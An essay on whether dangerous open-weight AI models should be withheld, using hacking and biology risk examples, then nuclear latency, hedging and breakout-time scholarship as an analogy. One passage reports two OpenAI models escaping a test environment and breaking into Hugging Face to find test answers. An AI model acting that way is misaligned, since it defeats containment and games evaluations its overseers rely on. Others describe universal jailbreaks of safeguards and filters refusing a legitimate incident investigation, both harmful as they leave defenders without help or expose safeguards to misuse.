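People lose less when a model is withheld if they can still use it in some other way. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the companies' models that are most capable of exploiting security flaws. Özcan and colleagues propose several tiers of access based on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Under either arrangement, outsiders can do less than they could with the weights.

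### When an equal model is already downloadable

Supporters of marginal-risk analysis object that a fixed limit is futile once attackers can download a model as capable as the one being withheld.

But two models with the same score may not be equally useful to an attacker. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, so running it takes expensive hardware. Many more people could run a model a tenth of the size with the same hacking skill, but a developer that compared only test scores would think releasing it gave attackers nothing new.

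Several dangerous models are also harder to contain than one. If there is only one, the sites that host it can take it down, and defenders can concentrate on the attacks it makes possible. Suppose these efforts have a 30% chance of keeping any given model away from casual criminals. With three equally good models, the chance of keeping all three away is 0.3³, or less than 3%, if the efforts succeed or fail independently. This argument is reasonable for a new or obscure model but poor for one like gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded millions of times a month, because the chance of containing it is already close to zero.

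A better reply is that an exception for existing capabilities would reward the first developer to break the rule. Once one company had published a 60-point model, all the others could do the same, so each would have reason to hope that another went first. The least careful developer would in effect set the limit for everyone. Without the exception, withholding a model will sometimes bring no immediate benefit, but the rule will still apply to everyone after one developer breaks it.

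The futility objection is much weaker when the equivalent model does not exist yet. If a rival will publish one in four months, withholding delays the threat to the hospital by four months. If a gang with such a model would have a 3% chance each month of breaking in, the delay spares the hospital a risk of about 11%. Any weaknesses the hospital repairs in that time will also stay repaired after the rival publishes.

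### Uncertain thresholds and interested companies

If nobody knows exactly where a threshold lies, whoever sets it has a lot of discretion and often has a commercial interest. Companies that sell access to closed models would benefit if free competitors disappeared. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, which used to focus on the theft of intellectual property, now names safety as its main worry about open weights. That worry may well be sincere, but a strict limit on open weights would also be good for Anthropic's business.

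Other companies would benefit from a lenient limit. In an August letter hosted by Microsoft (2026), supporters of open weights argued that America's leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem. Microsoft sells the cloud computing on which customers can run such models. A company that tests its own product also has a reason to set the limit where the product will pass. Gupta and colleagues chose some of their cut-offs after discussions with experts, and a different group might have chosen different numbers.

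Thresholds can take several forms, but none avoids the uncertainty. The Frontier Model Forum observes that a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm addresses risk directly but is difficult to apply reliably. Thresholds based on scenarios in which a model helps a particular attacker are closer to real harm, but the scenarios are hard to make complete and realistic. For biology, the Forum sees developers converging on thresholds based on how much a model helps non-experts cause harm.

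One remedy is to act before a model reaches the final threshold. The forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests keeping the red lines and adding lower levels based on whether a model removes bottlenecks, even without proof that it could help with an entire weapon. In the four-step example, a developer would respond when the chance of completing the third step began to rise. The developer would then have time to run better tests, though someone would still have to decide how large a rise is too large.

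Outside scrutiny would help with the conflict of interest. Zhang proposes that an independent body check whether a company's tests match the attackers named in its policy, and file the attacker profiles and results in a public register. Medical researchers similarly record their plans before a trial so they can't adjust them to suit the results. A company could still choose a convenient threshold, but it would have to do so before seeing the scores, and outsiders could compare its threshold with other companies' thresholds.

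Uncertainty about where the danger begins is as much a problem for marginal-risk analysis as for a fixed limit, because a developer has to know roughly where that point is to judge whether a small increase in capability matters.

### One developer's refusal does not bind the others

The remaining objection is that a careful developer can control only its own releases. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on American policy towards open-weight models and biological risk, notes that the best of these models are Chinese, while leading Western companies increasingly keep their models closed. If an American company withholds its weights, users may simply use a Chinese model instead.

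The effect of a developer's refusal to publish depends on how many others also refuse. Suppose twelve developers can build a model above the threshold, and each has an independent 5% chance of publishing one in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If one developer refuses to publish, the chance falls only to about 43%. But if a shared norm lowers every developer's chance to 1%, it falls to about 11%. A norm can therefore do a lot of good even if compliance is voluntary and imperfect.

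According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, developers still decide for themselves whether to publish a model, with no shared standards. DeepSeek's policy contains red lines, so the idea of a limit is not confined to Western companies that sell closed models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai then published the weights, so the delay did not amount to withholding the model until it was safe.

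Organizations other than developers could also follow a norm. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack. If the main download sites refused to host models above the threshold, a developer could still publish one elsewhere, but fewer people would find it.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that open release probably won't be sustainable in the long term, but argues for waiting until this is clear rather than spending political capital on an immediate ban. Its discussion of AI takeover relies on closed models staying about six months ahead of open ones, which would leave time to warn people and prepare. Against misuse, the same lead helps only if defenders can act quickly enough to use it. Papadatos is pessimistic about this because a ransomware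 gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

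## The view that models should be released and defences strengthened

Papadatos was disagreeing with Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, Delangue had said that the systems that stop one AI attack can fend off millions more. He and others think the best protection against dangerous models is to let defenders have them too. They would publish the weights of capable models, including some that could help criminals, and focus on making attacks fail. Unlike supporters of marginal-risk analysis, they might publish a model that gives attackers something new, provided defenders gain more from it.

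### Why restrictions weaken over time

Training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper every year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. By 2022, the AI company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 at a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing than GPT-3. A rule that restricts every model above a fixed level of capability therefore applies to more developers each year, including smaller ones, and one day perhaps to individuals. Bernardi and colleagues consider that both impractical and undesirable.

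Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, lead author of the six-step procedure for marginal risk, expect such rules to become steadily harsher. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that many organisations already know how to build capable models. In their follow-up for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that to contain dangerous capabilities, a government would have to restrict open weights and even API access to closed models, and might end up controlling what researchers can publish. They note that the United States once tried to restrict encryption software, which now protects online banking, but gave up after court rulings and policy changes.

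Some security officials also seem to accept that AI hacking capabilities can no longer be confined to well-meaning users. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) this way.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes about them, adds that many people who can download a model can't afford to run it. Lambert wrote Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in response to Claude Mythos, a closed model with exceptional hacking skills that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Lambert guessed that a model of this kind might have about 8 trillion parameters and need around a hundred high-end chips, at a cost of $10,000 a day. That would rule out most teenagers, but many gangs in Zhang's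 $50,000 to $1 million tier could afford $70,000 for a week. The barrier also fell quickly, as by October Lambert thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold of capability with a twenty-fifth of the parameters guessed in April.

### Defenders who need a model of their own

Delangue's argument draws on a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

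After detecting the intrusion, Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help reconstruct it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. Safety filters on the hosted models it tried first blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 logs. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

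In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Delangue says that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that "open-source is the fastest way to put them in everyone's hands". *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in a newsletter, describes similar trouble at another team, whose security requests Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused.

Delangue's company makes money from open models, but the attack is good evidence that investigators sometimes need a model that won't refuse their requests and that they can run in-house. It is weaker evidence for releasing more dangerous models, because defenders, like criminals, only need a model that is good enough for the task. GLM-5.2 was already public, and it was good enough for this investigation even though it trailed the best closed models.

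Companies that sell closed models can also solve part of the problem. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM-5.2 AI model* reports that after the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted teams fuller use of its models for defence. Delangue objects that all defenders need powerful models, "not just a few selected ones". A small hospital may not know it can apply. A vetted team still has to send its data to the provider, which can end its access at any time.

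### Control by a few companies

Access to a closed model depends on the company that runs it and on that company's government. Forlini recounts that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards on hacking. A foreign hospital that relied on either model for its security would have had to find a replacement at once. Lambert and Xu also object, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026), that Anthropic reduced its best model's abilities when customers used it to improve other companies' models. They see open weights as the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI.

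Systems that depend on the same few models also share those models' weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when self-spreading malicious programs called worms exploited the fact that so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter supporting open weights, likewise warns that a small number of closed models would become single points of failure. OpenAI and Google signed it, although both sell closed models.

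These are good reasons to want capable open-weight models to exist, but they don't mean developers must publish every dangerous one. A hospital could keep a weaker open-weight model as a backup. Ideally, developers would publish models that are good at ordinary work and bad at hacking, but this may be hard. Lambert suspects that a model can learn most of the relevant hacking skill by becoming extremely good at programming, which is one of the things customers want most.

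Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that widespread open-weight models could make AI harder to contain if it eventually becomes far more capable than people and difficult to control. They recommend promoting open models cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

### Stopping attacks at later steps

Safeguards inside a model are unreliable partly because the model lacks information about how people will use its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal someone's password. A marketer and a thief could both ask for the same persuasive email, and the model couldn't distinguish between them. The recipient's email system may still detect the message, whichever model wrote it.

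Bernardi and colleagues group such measures by the stage of an attack they address. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes the attempt fail, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds. For attacks on infrastructure, their suggestions include international agreements to prosecute the attackers, AI tools that find and repair weaknesses, and backup systems with rehearsed repair plans.

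Measures at different stages multiply each other's effects, because

yearly damage = attempts × share that succeed × loss per success.

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year to attack a region's hospitals, one in ten succeeds and each success costs the hospitals $2 million. They lose $20 million a year. A new open-weight model then triples the number of attempts, raising the annual loss to $60 million. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the cost of each success, the loss falls to 150 × 5% × $1 million, or $7.5 million, which is less than before the release.

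But until those measures are in place, the hospitals lose $5 million a month instead of about $1.7 million. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restrictions on models, and recommend releasing the most advanced models in stages to give society more time to adapt.

### Whether early spread is worse than late spread

People who argue for openness often conflate three claims: that dangerous capabilities will inevitably spread, that their spread is harmless, and that early spread is no worse than late spread. A developer deciding when to publish a model needs to know whether early spread is worse, and the first two claims do not answer that by themselves.

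If dangerous capabilities will inevitably spread, withholding a model can still be valuable, but only by delaying the spread until the counterfactual date, when an equally capable model would have become downloadable anyway.

Few people think that spread is completely harmless. Lambert comes fairly close to that view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), which largely stands by an earlier claim that an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have been "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". Lambert was nervous about the claim by the time of writing, and the months after GLM-5.3's release offer a partial test of it. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the absence of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety. If spread were harmless, a developer could publish at any time, because early spread would be no worse than late spread. Even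 if spread is harmful, that doesn't settle when to publish, since the harm might be the same whenever it came.

The hospital example shows when a delay helps. As before, a gang with a 60-point model has a 3% chance each month of breaking in, and a rival will publish such a model in month 4 if the developer doesn't publish one now. Suppose also that the hospital can end the risk by repairing its weaknesses, which takes four months.

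| Developer's decision and what others do | Gang has a model from | Hospital starts repairs | Months exposed | Chance of a break-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishes now | Month 0 | Month 0 | 4 | 11% |
| Waits, and the hospital does nothing until then | Month 4 | Month 4 | 4 | 11% |
| Waits, and the hospital starts halfway through with a closed model | Month 4 | Month 2 | 2 | 6% |
| Waits, and the hospital starts at once with a closed model | Month 4 | Month 0 | 0 | 0% |
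| Waits, but the gang misuses a closed model that refuses to help the hospital | Month 0 | Month 4 | 8 | 22% |

Early release is no worse than late release if the hospital would have ignored the threat until the weights were public, because delay only postpones the four dangerous months. If the hospital would respond sooner, the delay helps. If the gang can already use a closed model and the hospital can't, waiting doubles the time the hospital is exposed. This last scenario favours early release most, and it is close to how Delangue describes the present. It is also fairly plausible, because The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, general methods of getting round a model's safeguards, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

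Several supporters of openness accept that some delay is useful. Lambert called the six to eighteen months that open developers take to reproduce a closed model's capabilities "a total blessing". Narayanan and Kapoor write that testing models before deployment could, if done well, give defenders more time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also sees the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. So the disagreement is mainly about whether a developer that has just caught up should wait longer before releasing its model.

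### Defence against hacking

In hacking, finding a flaw can help both sides, because attackers can exploit it and defenders can repair it. Narayanan and Kapoor point to fuzzers, free programs that test software for flaws at a scale no person could match. Fuzzers have helped defenders, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. They admit that earlier transitions were painful. In the early years of the internet, for example, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

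After a flaw is found, though, the software company still has to write a repair and its customers have to install it. Suppose an attacker and the company find the same flaw on the same day. If the company takes ten days to write the repair and a hospital takes another 90 to install it, the hospital is exposed for 100 days. An AI model that helps the company write the repair in one day shortens the exposure only to 91 days. If the model also helps attackers find five times as many flaws, the hospital is much worse off.

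Defence could therefore keep pace at a large software company but fail at a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They want AI-assisted security testing for these organisations and payments to experts who find and report flaws in their systems. Free weights would make the testing cheaper, but a hospital with no security staff would still have nobody to run the model or install the repairs. Lambert concedes that hacking ability might be the red line beyond which releasing weights becomes "morally grey".

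### Defence against biological weapons

An attacker in biology faces longer delays. Even with a model's help, they have to obtain materials and equipment and do laboratory work that depends partly on hands-on skill. Each step gives defenders a chance to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders, including checks for DNA from dangerous organisms. They also recommend tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI.

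A DNA supplier that screens its orders protects everyone, whereas each hospital has to install its own software patches. But an attacker may only need to find one supplier that doesn't screen. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing defences against bioterrorism will also work against AI-assisted bioterrorism. This may be true of any single attempt, but a system that stops 95% of attempts will on average let one through if there are 20 attempts and five if there are 100. If a model leads more people to try, more attempts are likely to get through the same screening.

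Defenders in biology are at a serious disadvantage once an attack has succeeded. A hospital can restore its files from a backup, but a contagious disease keeps spreading while scientists develop a vaccine and manufacturers produce it. Defenders may also gain less from having the weights. A model that explains why someone's virus culture keeps dying helps that person grow the virus without making anyone else immune to it. DNA suppliers could use AI to screen orders, but there are far fewer suppliers than hospitals, so a closed developer could more easily give them all vetted access.

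The argument that defenders need their own models is strong for hacking but much weaker for biology, where the best argument for openness is that defenders can block the physical steps an attacker must take. If someone is building screening to block those steps, releasing a model that is dangerous in biology is worse before the screening is ready than after.

### If nobody uses the delay

Supporters of openness reply that governments often waste the extra time that restrictions give them. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions appeal to governments because a president can impose them alone and the burden falls mainly on AI companies. Protecting hospitals and screening DNA orders require legislation, money and cooperation between many organisations, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the American record on such work underwhelming. If restrictions become the main defence and someone then finds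 a much cheaper way to train models, the capability could spread suddenly when society has prepared very little.

This is a serious objection to restricting models without preparing for their spread. It also counts against early release, because a government that can't organise repairs in four quiet months may not manage them during a wave of attacks. Lambert is more optimistic and thinks people are good at muddling through and fixing immediate problems. An attack makes repairs more urgent, but Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

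How much a delay helps also depends on who can use the closed models in the meantime. Anthropic initially gave only a few partners access to Mythos. Hospitals could still benefit if those partners fixed the software hospitals use and the hospitals installed the fixes. In April, Lambert asked how much people could fix with months of private access to such a model, and what they would never fix.

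## What nuclear scholars found about latency, hedging and breakout time

Nuclear policy has dealt for decades with the similar question of how long a country that could build a nuclear weapon would need to finish one. A country has nuclear latency if it has the technology for a bomb but hasn't built one. Its government is hedging if it deliberately keeps open the option to build one. Breakout time is how long the country would need to produce enough material for one weapon after deciding to do so.

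*Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024) studies the politics of nuclear latency since the 1940s. Its theoretical chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, divides bomb-making into three tasks: getting the fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), turning it into a weapon, and fitting the weapon to a missile or other delivery system. The first is by far the hardest. Countries usually make the material themselves, either in enrichment plants, which raise the share of the isotope uranium-235, or in reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant also have civilian uses, so a country can get close to a bomb without its government deciding to build one.

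### Counting the countries that could build a bomb

Sagan (2010) begins *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* by asking how quickly each government could develop a nuclear weapon if it chose to. Earlier estimates of how many countries could build one varied widely. In 1984, the political scientist Stephen Meyer counted 34. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, said 40 in 2004. That year, the physicist Frank Barnaby implied that any country with a civilian nuclear programme qualified, which could mean as many as 69.

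The counts differed because the researchers measured different things. Meyer used ten indicators of general industrial capacity, including steel production and the supply of chemists and explosives specialists. Later researchers adapted this method into an index on which Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela had the highest possible latency in 2001. These countries ran research reactors but could not make fissile material, so few analysts would have said they were close to a bomb.

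Sagan doubted that a better index would solve the problem. He wrote that "any general measure of 'nuclear latency' is likely to be a chimera" (quoted in Shaw 2022, *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*). The speed of a weapons programme depends on a country's choice of technology, its politics and its economy, and these affect each other. He also objected to the habit of studying the supply of nuclear technology separately from the demand for weapons, because having the technology can change what a government wants.

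Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach followed one part of Sagan's advice in a dataset they published in 2015. They looked for enrichment and reprocessing plants and left out steel and chemists. They searched the records of all 69 countries that had built a research reactor, since a country without one was very unlikely to have anything more advanced. They included a plant if at least two independent sources confirmed it. For each plant, they recorded the years of operation, the size, whether it had a military purpose, whether the government had built it in secret, and whether inspectors had access.

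Nuclear scholars found 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Only 10 of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons. About 60% of the plants had a military use at some point, and 21 of the 31 countries had built at least one plant in secret. The number in operation peaked in 1987, with 99 plants in 22 countries.

Fuhrmann and Tkach counted a country as latent if it had a single working plant of any size, but 40% of the plants were laboratories, some of which could produce only tiny amounts of fissile material. Yugoslavia and Japan therefore got the same score. Fuhrmann's book extends the count to 33 countries and distinguishes cases like Yugoslavia and Japan by dividing latency into partial and full. Lodgaard explains in a review that partial latency means being able to make grams of fissile material in a laboratory, and full latency means being able to make enough for at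 least one bomb. Thirteen countries reached partial latency and stopped, ten reached full latency and stopped, and ten built weapons.

A count of plants can also miss countries that have none but could build a bomb quickly. Fuhrmann thinks a highly industrialised country without an enrichment programme might manage it in under a year if it made the bomb its top priority. The United States had made little progress on enrichment or reprocessing when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and it had a weapon less than four years later. Estimates vary even for a well-studied country such as Japan. In 1999, the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Japan could build a crude device within a year, while other analysts have said two years or less than six months. Sagan's doubts seem justified if the aim is to give each country a single number. The dataset is more useful for the simpler question of which countries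 have already done the hardest part.

### Keeping the option open

In the 1960s, officials feared that dozens of states would soon have nuclear weapons. Most of these states never built one, and some had planned not to. *Never Say Never Again* (Levite, 2002) attributes this partly to a political climate, created by the United States, that discouraged acquiring nuclear weapons, and partly to hedging. Levite defined hedging as a strategy of keeping, or at least appearing to keep, a realistic option to acquire nuclear weapons using the country's own technology, within several weeks to a few years.

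The words "appearing to keep" matter because a government can benefit from being thought close to a bomb even if its engineers know it is not. Hedging also requires intent, whereas a country can acquire latency just by running a large nuclear power industry.

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, first treated hedging as one strategy among four in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017). Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) divides hedging into three kinds by what is holding the government back. The table follows Shaw's account of the book, with examples from MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*.

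| Kind of hedging | The country's situation | What might lead it to build a bomb | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | No acute threat | A serious threat appearing | Brazil |
| Insurance | An acute threat, but a great power has formally promised protection | Losing faith in the protector | Japan |
| Hard | An acute threat, no formal promise and no agreement at home about wanting a bomb | Agreement at home | Sweden |

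Narang expects a country to stop hedging and start building a bomb if it faces an acute threat without a protector and its politicians agree that they want one. A country strong enough to ignore foreign pressure can sprint, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. A weaker one may find a powerful ally willing to tolerate its programme, as Pakistan did when the United States needed its help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Otherwise it has to hide the programme and can expect an attack if anyone discovers it.

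Japan shows how hedging can influence an ally as well as an enemy. Satoshi Morimoto, a former defence minister, called the country's civilian nuclear programme a "latent deterrent". When Japan's surroundings become more dangerous, its leaders tend to mention in public that it could build nuclear weapons, and the United States has responded each time by repeating its promise to protect Japan. It is hard to say how serious the threat is. Narang raises the possibility that Japanese politicians would never agree to carry it out, in which case Japan gets reassurance by hinting at a step it would not take.

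Analysts can use Narang's scheme without measuring latency, but they have to judge what a government intends, and an enrichment plant looks much the same whether its owner is hedging or hiding. Shaw adds that Narang studied only countries that had seriously considered the bomb. The theory therefore can't explain why most countries never did, including some that invested heavily in nuclear technology.

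### Whether latency makes a country safer

A country close to having a bomb might deter attackers, or it might give them a reason to attack before it finishes building one. Fuhrmann describes three ways latency could deter an attack. The country may threaten only to build nuclear weapons, which its rivals would dislike even if it never used them. It may threaten to build a weapon and use it later in the same war. Or its rivals may worry that it already has one.

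Each has happened to some extent. In 1977, General Ivan Kukoč of Yugoslavia warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and that a world war would follow. A Japanese defence official has said that Japan would probably start a weapons programme if a North Korean missile hit it. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Saddam Hussein might have a bomb, but the Americans attacked anyway. Saddam had ordered a crash programme in August 1990, hoping for a first weapon by April 1991, but it failed.

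Critics such as the political scientist Kenneth Waltz think the delay ruins the threat. A country that needs years to build a bomb could lose a war before finishing it. In 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month. An attacker may also bomb the country's nuclear plants first. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear sites to stop a weapons programme.

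The statistical evidence is mixed. Fuhrmann and Tkach applied their dataset to military disputes between 1945 and 2000 and found that a latent country was nearly 40% less likely to be the target of one than a similar country without latency. That result held when they accounted for active bomb programmes. Latent countries also seemed 77% more likely to start disputes, but this result was no longer statistically significant once bomb programmes were included. They called the findings far from definitive because they showed a correlation and not necessarily a cause.

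Two years later, Mehta and Whitlark (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*. They also defined latency by enrichment and reprocessing plants, but looked at bargaining as well as military outcomes. They found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence", and expected it to do Iran's economy and military more harm than good.

Fuhrmann's book offers a way to reconcile these results by arguing that the effect depends on what the country seems to be planning. Fuhrmann compared pairs of rival countries between 1946 and 2010, before and after one of them became able to make fissile material, and used their UN votes to measure how closely their foreign policies matched. The two countries' policies became 8 to 12% more alike over at least the next six years if the newly latent country was not rushing to build a bomb, and 10 to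 32% less alike if it was. Latent countries that showed restraint also had fewer international crises and were able to deter rivals from arming, while those that raced for a bomb faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

This is probably the best explanation available, though UN votes are only a rough guide to whether a country is safe. Some governments may show restraint because relations with their rivals are already improving. Fuhrmann used statistical matching to make the comparisons fairer, but no method can fully separate a government's nuclear intentions from the rest of its foreign policy.

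Restraint would matter because an attacker cares about how much an attack would raise the chance of its victim acquiring nuclear weapons. In an invented example, the attacker values a border province at 10 and would lose 60 if the victim acquired them.

| Victim's nuclear programme | Chance of a bomb if attacked | Chance of a bomb if left alone | Added chance | Expected cost of attacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
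| No enrichment plant | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 3 |
| Working plant, no rush to build a bomb | 60% | 15% | 45 points | 27 |
| Working plant, racing for a bomb | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 3 |

Only the country in the middle row deters the attack, because the attacker's expected loss of 27 exceeds the value of the province. The country without a plant can't make a credible threat, and the one racing for a bomb has nothing to offer in return for being left alone. The racing country's position is even worse if the attacker can destroy its plants. If bombing them would cut the chance of a weapon from 90% to 50%, the attacker would reduce its expected loss by 24 and also gain the province. Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin used roughly this argument to justify bombing Iraq's reactor in 1981.

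Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, found a similar pattern when countries use latency to win concessions from the United States instead of to prevent an attack. Bargaining works best in a "sweet spot" between too little latency and too much. A country with hardly any nuclear technology has nothing to bargain with, while one that can already produce fissile material and turn it into a weapon struggles to convince others that it will stop if they make concessions. Volpe's 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*, develops this conflict between threatening and reassuring. Fuhrmann is more optimistic, and thinks even countries with advanced nuclear technology can reassure others by accepting inspections and avoiding work that only makes sense for a weapon.

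The technology can also influence other governments only if they know about it. In the early 1980s, Belgium could probably have built a bomb as quickly as Argentina. Argentina's active enrichment programme worried other governments, but nobody seems to have been thinking about a Belgian bomb.

### How to calculate breakout time

Breakout time is a narrower measure than latency because it counts only the time needed to produce fissile material. The target is usually what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, the approximate amount at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. That amount is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for some manufacturing losses. They are meant to help inspectors decide how much missing material should alarm them, and don't describe any particular weapon.

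For uranium, the basic calculation is

breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ work the installed centrifuges can do per month.

Most modern enrichment plants use fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. A country can shorten its breakout time by installing more or better centrifuges, which increases its enrichment capacity. It can also stockpile partly enriched uranium, which reduces the amount of enrichment left to do.

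A stockpile of enriched uranium shortens breakout time by more than its enrichment level suggests. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of unwanted uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Ordinary reactor fuel, which is around 4% uranium-235, has about 24, so most of the unwanted atoms are already gone, even though 4% sounds far from the 90% usually described as weapons-grade. In the table, 100 units is the work needed to enrich natural uranium to one significant quantity at weapons grade. The table assumes that the plant can do 10 units a month and that the country has as much of each starting material as it needs. Figures for remaining work are rounded.

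| Starting material | Uranium-238 atoms for each atom of uranium-235 | Work still needed | Breakout time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 140 | 100 units | 10 months |
| Reactor fuel (about 4%) | 24 | About 30 units | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | 4 | About 10 units | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | Less than 1 | About 1 unit | A few days |

If the stockpile is too small for a whole bomb, the country has to make the rest from natural uranium. Suppose it has half the reactor-grade uranium it needs. The half of the bomb material made from reactor-grade uranium then takes 15 units of work and the half made from natural uranium takes 50, so the breakout time is 6.5 months instead of 3.

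The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers changed both parts of the fraction. The Obama administration estimated that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in two to three months, and wanted to extend this to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, of which 5,060 would enrich uranium. It also agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep a stock of no more than 300 kg, well short of what it would need for one weapon. Cutting centrifuges alone would not have been enough, because Iran had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and starting from that would have saved it most of the enrichment work.

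The one-year breakout time was meant to give other governments time to respond. If a breakout takes twelve months and inspectors notice it after one, governments have eleven months for sanctions, negotiation or an attack. If a breakout takes ten days and inspectors visit once a month, it could be over before they arrive.

The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the following year and started enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. In 2023, a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days. Part of this speed came from better centrifuges, but the calculation shows how much the stockpile contributed. A plant that needs ten months starting with natural uranium needs only a few days starting with uranium enriched to 60%.

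In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. The IAEA estimated that just before the attacks Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors lost access to the bombed sites and could not confirm what had happened to the material. Iran's breakout time became harder to estimate, because nobody outside Iran could be sure how much of the stockpile it could still reach or whether it had working centrifuges elsewhere.

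A small hidden plant would be dangerous mainly if the country still had its stockpile of enriched uranium. At half a unit of work a month, the plant would take 200 months, or nearly 17 years, to make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium, but only two months from uranium enriched to 60%. Destroying a country's large plants may therefore achieve less than it seems to if the enriched uranium survives.

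### What the figure leaves out

A country that has finished a breakout still has to turn the material into a weapon and find a way to deliver it. The experts Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier, whom Fuhrmann quotes, write that making a bomb is not easy but is "not as difficult as many believe" once a country has the material. American officials have estimated that Iran would need several months to more than a year for this stage, and a warhead small and reliable enough for a missile takes longer than a crude device. A two-week breakout time therefore leaves out most of the wait for a usable weapon.

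This later work is also harder to see. Enrichment plants are large and contain material that inspectors can weigh, while a few engineers can work on a weapon in ordinary laboratories. The breakout figure is popular partly because it covers the stage that outsiders can measure best.

The breakout calculation usually assumes that the country will use plants that inspectors know about, but a government that expects an attack has good reason to use others. The United States knew about Iran's secret enrichment plant near Qom for three years before revealing it in 2009, and another government might not have found it. Components are easier to hide than whole plants. Just before the 1991 war, the Iraqi scientist Mahdi Obeidi buried parts of a centrifuge system under a rose bush in his garden.

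Narang's theory makes this a serious problem because it predicts that most future attempts to build a bomb will be secret. Shaw concludes from it that governments should get better at finding hidden programmes. A long breakout time at declared sites doesn't help much if the country is working at an undeclared one, but it may still be worth having because it removes the quickest route and leaves the country with a slower and riskier one.

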